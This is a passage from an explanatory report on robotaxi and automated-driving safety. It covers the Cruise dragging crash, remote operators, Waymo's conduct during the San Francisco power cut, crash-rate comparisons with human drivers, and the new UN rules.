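| 1 | Minor fault that needs a service | Finish the day's work |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under tighter limits if necessary, then return to the depot |
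| 3 | Fault that threatens the car's ability to drive | Pull over at a safe place by the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the backup system and steer clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

Cars with the worst faults stop in the most dangerous places because they can't reach anywhere safer. This is reasonable when the fault is bad luck, but less so when the car was never able to find a better place. Stanford CIS (2022), a law and technology centre, therefore distinguishes the stop a system can achieve from the stop people should expect of it. Suppose a car has working brakes and steering and an empty hard shoulder beside it, but its software can't recognise hard shoulders. Stopping in the lane is the best it can do, but falls short of what other drivers should expect.

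Moving to a better place also carries risk, especially when the car has just hit something and doesn't know what.

### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street in San Francisco, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed what happened next from the car's data.

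The light turned green and both cars pulled away. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, and crossed the robotaxi's lane in 2.6 seconds. The robotaxi meanwhile sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would clear its lane in time. She did, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that accelerating towards her may have broken California law and left less time to respond to a surprise.

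Oncoming traffic blocked the pedestrian's way, so she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths on which she and the Nissan could collide, but it checked only whether either of them would obstruct the robotaxi. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. It carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, then threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

She landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The software could not track her steadily as she tumbled, and it sent the brake command only a quarter of a second before impact, when it detected something in the road. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

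Exponent calculated that the car could have narrowly avoided her by braking when she landed. A human driver probably couldn't have, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Exponent also says the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before she landed.

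The robotaxi now had to classify the collision. Its software used the last tracking data from before the impact, when only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view of the relevant lidar sensors. The software therefore wrongly placed her at the side of the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact of this kind.

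The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the car set off again with the woman underneath.

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. The software treated this difference as a fault and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

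If either the impact location or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed still. Recognising her as a person would not have helped at this stage, because the software already treated anything the car hit that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Exponent found no evidence of broken hardware or a software malfunction. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

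A rough calculation supports staying put. Suppose that waiting two minutes in the lane for a remote assistant to look around carries a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of a serious injury from another vehicle, and that driving off with someone underneath is certain to injure them seriously. Moving is then safer only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit an unidentified object can't rule out a trapped person with that much certainty.

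Koopman suggests that the design may have been influenced by public criticism of stranded Cruise vehicles, which had repeatedly blocked San Francisco's streets. Moving aside quickly addresses that criticism when a vehicle breaks down, but it is a poor response to a collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

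### What remote staff can see and do

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. They had slightly delayed video and sound, and one reported seeing her thrown onto the bonnet. The car also sent two recorded clips, of 3 and 14 seconds, but neither showed the dragging. The staff might have prevented the dragging if the software had waited for them before moving the car. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander did, and the rescuers then used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still.

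A British paper for UN experts in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes four kinds of remote support. Staff can observe a fleet, disable its automated driving, give a vehicle information while it continues to drive itself, or drive it from a distance. Waymo's "fleet response" agents do the third job by answering queries from the software, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

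An assistant who only answers questions can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre. In Austin, a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus after an assistant wrongly answered "No". The software can guard against such errors by treating the answer as evidence rather than fact. Suppose the software is 90% sure that a bus has its signals on, and assistants answer questions about this correctly 98 times in 100 (both figures are invented). After a "No", there is still about a 16% chance that the signals are on. That is far too high to drive past children, so the car should keep waiting and ask someone else.

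Remote driving brings more direct problems. Tesla has reported three collisions that happened while a remote operator was in control, including two in Austin. In July 2025, a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and the operator drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, an operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph, ArenaEV reports. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

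The third car had stopped on a dead-end road in Houston in May 2026. A remote operator trying to get it out drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) points out that this was the first of the three crashes that Tesla formally classified as remote operation. A search of the official data for that category would have missed the earlier two.

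Tesla told regulators that it allows remote driving only below 10 mph, Self Driving Cars 360 reports. The limit makes sense because of the delay in the connection. Suppose this delays the operator's correction by half a second, an invented figure that excludes the operator's reaction time. A car at 9 mph would travel two metres in that time. At 2 mph it would travel less than half a metre, so a poor view of the ground is a more likely explanation for the tree stump than delay.

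These crashes were minor, and we can't calculate a crash rate from three of them without knowing how many times operators took control. But operators take over in places where the software has already had trouble, and they can't feel the slope or lean out of the window.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, Hoodline (2025) reports. Traffic lights went out across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

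Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the software sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

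The number of cars one remote assistant can handle depends on how often the cars request help. Suppose each car sends two requests an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. One assistant could serve at most 60 cars. If a power cut makes every car send 30 requests an hour, the same assistant can serve only four. (These figures are invented, not Waymo's.) A citywide event can make normally generous staffing inadequate within minutes, because the whole fleet needs help at once.

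Walford reports that the outage stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo vehicles. This figure may count some cars more than once, since it is about half of the 3,067 vehicles Waymo recalled nationwide that month.

Waymo paused its service during the outage, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet's software to tell the cars about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

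The update addresses the cause Waymo identified but gives up some of the protection the checks provided. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often assistants had stopped cars from making mistakes at dark junctions, which Waymo's account doesn't cover. Sending assistants fewer questions would help in a wider disaster. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the road. A car that can't reach an assistant needs a safe way to proceed, or at least to get out of the way.

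### Reporting a bad stop

The UN rules leave manufacturers a lot of freedom over where a vehicle stops. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space.

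That flexibility is sensible, because the best place to stop depends on the fault and the road. But it makes reporting more important, and the draft rules didn't cover enough. In *ADS* (2026), an April proposal, the engineering association SAE noted that manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place or require a report when the vehicle came into conflict with other traffic on its way to the stop.

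Under that wording, a car that stopped just beyond a blind bend would count as having completed its fallback successfully. If another car hit it, the collision itself might have to be reported, but a regulator would learn little from the many similar stops that ended without a crash. The draft also restricted unreasonable disruption to traffic, which might cover some of these cases. The UN forum adopted the rules in June, but in October Britain still listed reporting after such stops among the issues for experts to discuss.

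Manufacturers could report where each vehicle stopped, for how long and how fast the surrounding traffic was moving. Regulators could then look for patterns without needing a perfect definition of "unsafe".

### Handing control to a person

Some automated cars can ask a person on board to drive, which works only if that person is ready. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people take back control of a simulated car at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which the car would travel about 60 to 800 metres. They were slower when they had been doing something else.

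*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that people took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been using a handheld device. A fast takeover can still be a poor one, because the person may grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong.

Long, uneventful drives make it harder to stay ready. The operator in the Tempe crash was distracted even though her job was to watch the road. An owner who has been told that the car is driving has even less reason to keep watching.

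A handover therefore suits a limit the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway section where it can drive itself. It is a poor response to a pedestrian two seconds ahead. The system must also be able to stop safely by itself, since the person asked to take over may be asleep or ill.

The UN rules require the system to assess whether the user is available to take over and, before it hands over control, whether they are "suitably engaged". In the version experts discussed in 2026, signs of engagement included contact with the steering wheel and looking at the relevant area, such as the windscreen or a mirror. A camera can check where the user is looking, but not whether they have understood the situation, for example that the lane ahead is closed.

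Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter handover tests in October. They want the user to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. Any film or game the car had allowed during automated driving would switch off when the handover began. The car would reduce its control gradually, and could take it back if the user was driving unsafely. If the user still wasn't engaged when the time ran out, the car would cancel the handover and stop.

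Switching off the film seems especially worthwhile because it is easy and removes a reason to ignore the warning, though it wouldn't stop a film on the user's own phone.

### When drivers trust assistance too much

With driver assistance there is no handover, because the human is supposed to be driving all along. This arrangement failed in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, when a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot assistance system switched on ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). She died and he was seriously injured.

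The driver, George McGee, said he had dropped his phone and bent down to get it. Local 10's *Miami federal jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025) reports that the families accused Tesla of marketing Autopilot as more capable than it was. Their lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said Tesla designed it for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers using it elsewhere, according to his firm, Singleton Schreiber. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame.

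In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages (Reuters, *Tesla ordered by Florida jury to pay $243 million*, 2025). Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Condon, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025).

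One crash verdict can't show how many drivers misunderstand these systems. People also reach for phones in cars with no assistance, so McGee might have done the same in an older car. But a system that steers well for miles makes it feel safer to look away, and the danger is greatest where the road changes. At 60 mph, a driver who looks down for three seconds travels 80 metres, easily far enough to miss a stop sign.

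The jury's division of blame seems reasonable in principle, whatever the right amount of damages. A driver who has agreed to watch the road is responsible for watching it. The manufacturer decides where the system will switch on and what it is called, and can predict that some drivers will trust it too much. Restricting a system designed for motorways to motorways would protect drivers who never read the manual and people standing beside the road.

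### Before setting off

An operator needs a plan for when many of its vehicles stop at once. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo acknowledged at a hearing on the San Francisco outage that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. City officials and the company agreed that they relied too heavily on first responders to move disabled vehicles. Moving robotaxis keeps firefighters from emergencies, so the operator needs its own recovery crews nearby. It also needs hotline staff who don't have to handle requests from its vehicles.

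Robotaxis are harder to clear from the road when they block each other. Stanford CIS notes that some vehicles may have to move before others can, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. The European Commission has proposed that the UN rules include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and Britain has suggested considering what a vehicle should do when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. San Francisco had more trouble on 4 July 2026, when Waymos caught in gridlock had to be towed. That month, the head of NHTSA gave developers until the end of the month to stop their vehicles interfering with emergency crews.

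Robotaxi passengers don't need to know how to drive, but they should know how to reach the support staff and how to get out if the car loses power. The car may stop in a traffic lane, so they should also know to check for passing traffic before opening a door.

A car buyer most needs to know whether the owner or the car is driving when the system is on. If the owner is driving, they should keep their phone out of reach, however well the car steers. If the car drives itself but may need the owner to take over, the owner should find out which roads it works on, how much warning it gives and what it does if nobody responds. It is worth practising a handover on a quiet road before relying on one at 70 mph.

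## Whether automated vehicles crash less, and how safe is safe enough

Stalled robotaxis and missed school buses show how automated vehicles fail, but not whether they crash more or less often than human drivers. For years, people who argued that automated vehicles are safer relied mainly on one statistic about human error. Waymo's vehicles have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash record with that of human drivers.

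### The 94% figure

The statistic comes from a crash survey that NHTSA ran from 2005 to 2007 and summarised in *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2018). Investigators studied 5,470 crashes, representing about 2.2 million nationwide, and looked for a "critical reason" for each. According to the copy in Safe Home Alabama's *Traffic Safety Facts 2015*, they assigned that reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in about 2%, and to the environment, such as a slick road, in another 2%.

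The critical reason is only the last event in the chain leading to a crash. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) quotes NHTSA's warning that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". If a driver on a wide, unlit road sees a pedestrian too late, the survey may record a driver error, even though a street lamp or a lower speed limit would have prevented the collision.

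Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, automated vehicles might not prevent that many, because they could also crash where people would not. Suppose human drivers meet 1,000 dangerous moments in a million miles of city driving, handle 996 safely and crash in the other four. Automated vehicles that avoided those four crashes but crashed in five of the other 996 moments would crash more often than people do. These figures are invented, although four crashes per million miles is close to the real rate.

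Automated vehicles can also crash in ways that people rarely do, as Uber's test car did in Tempe. The 94% figure shows plenty of room for improvement, but finding out how much a particular vehicle improves on human drivers requires counting its crashes.

### Waymo's record

Waymo regularly publishes updated crash counts. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was at fault. Some counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

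| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The first row produced the headlines in September, such as Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). That figure is based on only three crashes, so after allowing for chance, the true reduction is somewhere between about 85% and 99%. Even 85% would be a large improvement.

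Waymo's researchers had already published a comparison over 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, reporting 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The results have hardly changed since then, though the mileage is now nearly five times as large.

Waymo's cars do least well at avoiding rear-end collisions. They were in 88 that caused an injury, which is 48% fewer than expected but nearly half of all their injury crashes. Usually the other vehicle ran into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

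When a Waymo seemed to make a mistake, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. About two minutes later, a driver trying to get around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

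Insurance claims are another measure of safety, focused on damage for which other people hold the car's operator responsible. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies, which Waymo summarises. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. Over 25 million miles, they had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The second study also compared them with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment than older cars. Waymo's cars still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

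The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes in federal crash reports from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that 78% would not have been reported. The remaining crashes included 64 involving driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all these crashes and 81% lower for those with injuries.

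In two of their results, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, by 3% in Austin and by 19% for crashes with cyclists. But the Austin result was based on two crashes and the cyclist result on three. Waymo's later figures, which include 21 million miles in Austin, show an injury crash rate there 84% below the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues analyzed the data independently, but they had to take the mileage from Waymo and the crash descriptions from the companies' own reports. Waymo would still have had difficulty hiding a poor record, because federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and other people at the scene would know about the crash.

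### Problems with the human benchmark

Human crashes are harder to count than Waymo's. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for underreporting. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.8, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so if anything those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

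The choice of streets for the human benchmark makes a bigger difference. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the one in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs. Waymo's cars had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco than the IIHS benchmark.

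Waymo's approach seems fairer, because a robotaxi spends much of its day on crowded streets. But it makes the percentages for individual cities a misleading guide to how well the cars drive there. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, although its cars crash at similar rates in both, 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The reductions differ mostly because the human benchmark is higher in San Francisco.

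Neither comparison covers freeways or snow. They also don't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. This may bias the comparisons against Waymo. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which could mean that Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher.

Empty cars also affect the comparison. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS study's 64 crashes had nobody on board, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain most of the reduction, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off fell by the same 82%. But for someone deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi, the injury figures slightly overstate the safety benefit.

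Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle. This is reasonable because police data on human drivers leave them out too. But the rule excludes the crash on US 101, and a car that tends to stop in odd places may cause more crashes of this kind than a human driver does. To find out, someone would need to count these crashes separately for automated vehicles and human drivers.

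Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy objected in 2019 that the safety argument relies on comparing machines with drunk and distracted drivers. Researchers can't calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A rough calculation still shows how much the objection could matter. Suppose that impaired, distracted and reckless driving makes up a tenth of all miles and accounts for two thirds of injury crashes (both figures are invented). The remaining driving would then produce about 1.4 injury crashes per million miles, about twice Waymo's rate of 0.67. To match Waymo's cars, a driver would have to be between five and six times safer than average, and though some people probably are, far more believe they are.

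### Other operators

There is much less evidence about other companies. In July 2026, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). At the rate in Waymo's benchmark for Austin, average human drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and nearly 30% of the time they would have none. Tesla's cars could therefore have been much safer than human drivers, about as safe, or somewhat less safe. Tesla's fleet has driven much further since, but Understanding AI found that it redacts most of the important information in its crash reports, including the description of what happened.

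Understanding AI also found that between August 2025 and March 2026, Zoox had five injury crashes and May Mobility, which runs small services in several American cities, had two. Some of these vehicles had a safety driver. Nobody can calculate crash rates from these counts without each company's mileage. Teoh and colleagues had the same problem with Cruise, whose driverless cars had 41 crashes serious enough for their study.

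Baidu's Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, enough for a good comparison, but the Chinese government doesn't publish crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors take down people's posts about automated vehicle crashes. Waymo's results may not apply to other companies' cars.

### What the deaths can show

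Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles tell us little about them. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

e^(−rn)

If a fleet's death rate is *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million miles, about the American average in 2024, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, made the same calculation in 2016 with a slightly lower rate and got 275 million.

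Human driving has since become less deadly, so the target has moved. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and it would take 273 million miles to show that automated vehicles beat it. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would take 303 million. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), from the National Safety Council, a non-profit whose counts run higher, estimates 1.12 for the first half of the year.

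Waymo would almost have reached the target for 2025 by the end of June if nobody had died. But its cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by August 2026, according to *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas injury lawyer's page that draws on federal and police reports. In January 2025, a collision between several vehicles in San Francisco killed someone. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and another vehicle then struck him. In Dallas, an SUV threw a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo, a crash also reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026). These accounts don't establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

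Two of the three crashes happened before the end of June. With two deaths instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, which puts the upper limit on Waymo's rate at 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the national average. Waymo would have to drive about 570 million miles with only two deaths to show a rate below 1.10.

The national average isn't quite comparable with this count for Waymo, however. The average counts each death once, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash in which one of its cars was hit, and a fatal crash often involves several vehicles. In the IIHS data, which allow a fairer comparison, human-driven vehicles on non-freeway roads in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six such crashes over Waymo's distance, while Waymo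 was in two. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, a result that good would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

This is encouraging, but it just misses the 5% threshold that researchers usually require. Waymo probably drove another 35 million miles in July and August, judging by its pace since the end of March, when its reported total was 220 million. The Dallas crash was its third. Including those months weakens the result, raising the chance of doing that well by luck to about 10%. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately, which seems right. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, though nobody has yet demonstrated one.

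### When the average improves but someone is worse off

A lower average risk of death can hide a higher risk for some people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in vehicles and 20 pedestrians a year, and an automated fleet driving the same distance would kill 20 people in vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 50, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half.

Waymo's figures show no sign of this for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists as groups, but its published comparison doesn't separate children from adults, or wheelchair users from other pedestrians. The school bus violations endangered children but caused no reported collisions, so they added nothing to the injury figures. A fault in one rare situation can persist for months without changing a total that covers hundreds of millions of miles.

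The total also combines every version of the software Waymo has used. This makes the average more precise, but a passenger rides with only the latest version. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, there would be eight more than usual over about 12 million miles. That increase would be easy to miss in a total of 183, so Waymo and its regulators need to look at recent months separately.

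More travel could cancel some of the safety benefit. At Waymo's injury-crash rate, about five and a half robotaxi miles, including empty miles between passengers, could replace each mile driven by an average human before injury crashes increased. If a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, every robotaxi mile adds some risk to the street. Waymo says its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but this isn't the right calculation.

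### How much safer people want the cars to be

People seem to expect automated cars to be much safer than human-driven ones. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe for people to tolerate them equally. Half of the participants hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

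By Waymo's own figures, its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as the average driver for injury crashes, which meets the first of these standards. For serious injuries the ratio is about 19, well below the hundredfold standard. If all American traffic met that standard, about 370 people a year would die on the roads instead of roughly 36,600.

In 2021, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan identified two reasons for such demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. Many people consider themselves better drivers than average, so a car that is only somewhat better than average seems less safe to them than their own driving. Someone who believes they have half as many crashes as the average driver would see no benefit in a car that has 40% fewer. People are also reluctant to trust an algorithm even when it performs better than a person, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Both biases were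 hard to change, and Shariff and colleagues suggested that advocates may have put too much emphasis on safety when promoting the cars.

Surveys like these probably overstate how much safety people will insist on in practice. Many passengers now pay to ride in robotaxis, presumably without working out whether the car is five or a hundred times safer than their own driving. But a cyclist on the same street, unlike the passengers, hasn't chosen to take the risk and may reasonably want a stricter standard.

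Public reaction also depends on whom people blame. In 2020, Awad and colleagues, who had run the Moral Machine, asked people about hypothetical cases in which a car under the shared control of a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient on faulty driver assistance, and argued for setting standards through national law instead. The Florida jury in the Key Largo case put most of the blame on the driver, but it also awarded large punitive damages against Tesla.

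In experiments published in 2025 as *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability*, De Freitas and colleagues described crashes in which an automated vehicle was not at fault. Participants held its maker more liable than a human driver in the same position, because the automated vehicle drew their attention and they imagined ways it could have avoided the crash. Other drivers cause most of Waymo's serious crashes, and a robotaxi has no human driver to share the blame, so companies may face public anger, and perhaps legal costs, that their cars' driving doesn't justify.

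### Deploying early or waiting

Some people think companies should deploy automated vehicles as soon as they are safer than the average human driver. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) describes an analysis by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin as a compelling case for treating the cars as a public health breakthrough. On this view, each year spent waiting for better vehicles allows deaths that the current ones could prevent.

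*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, modelled the effects of allowing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver or waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives under nearly all the assumptions tested. Much of the long-term benefit depends on the cars improving faster once they are on the road.

A simpler calculation shows that the case for starting early depends on how it affects the arrival of better cars. Suppose automated cars drive a tenth of American miles. If they cause 10% fewer deaths than average drivers, they save about 370 lives a year, or 3,700 over ten years. Cars that cause 80% fewer deaths would save about 2,900 a year. If starting early delayed these better cars by more than about 15 months, for instance because a terrible crash turned the public against them, it would lead to more deaths than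 it prevented. Such a delay is possible. Teoh and colleagues note that one notorious crash was enough to end Uber's driverless programme, and another to end Cruise's. Starting early could also make the better cars arrive sooner, which would make the argument for it much stronger.

Those who want a stricter standard also make the practical objection that showing a car is 10% safer from road deaths would take roughly 25 billion miles of driving. Without that evidence, a company that aimed for a 10% improvement might easily release a car that was 10% worse. Requiring a large margin makes up for some of that uncertainty. It also gives some protection to groups who might fare worse than average and to people who never agreed to share the road with automated vehicles.

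David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". On the city streets where those cars have driven most, the reduction in injuries is large enough to meet most stricter standards, so the two positions now lead to much the same answer. The disagreement matters more for companies that are just starting.

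A new company can provide useful evidence after millions of miles rather than billions, because injury crashes are far more common than deaths. After about three million miles, a fleet with half the human rate of injury crashes would have an even chance of showing that it beat the human average. A hundred cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover that distance in less than seven months. A city could reasonably let a company start with a fleet of that size and expand as results came in, provided the company published both its mileage and its crashes.

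## What regulators require before vehicles are allowed on the road

A company putting its first hundred cars on the road has no crash record, so someone has to judge those cars on other evidence. In Europe and Britain, an authority does this before the cars go into service. In the United States, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards, none of which cover how the software drives. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules meant to work under both systems.

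### Two UN instruments

The forum adopted two texts with largely the same technical content but different legal force. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan and South Korea use. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose whether to write into national law. A country that can't adopt it has to tell the forum why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Most of the world's robotaxis run in the United States and China, where the binding text doesn't apply.

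Regulation 185 is still in its six-month objection period. Unless enough countries object to block it, it will be adopted and take effect around 30 January 2027, according to the United Nations notice. It won't apply in countries that have objected or said they don't intend to apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

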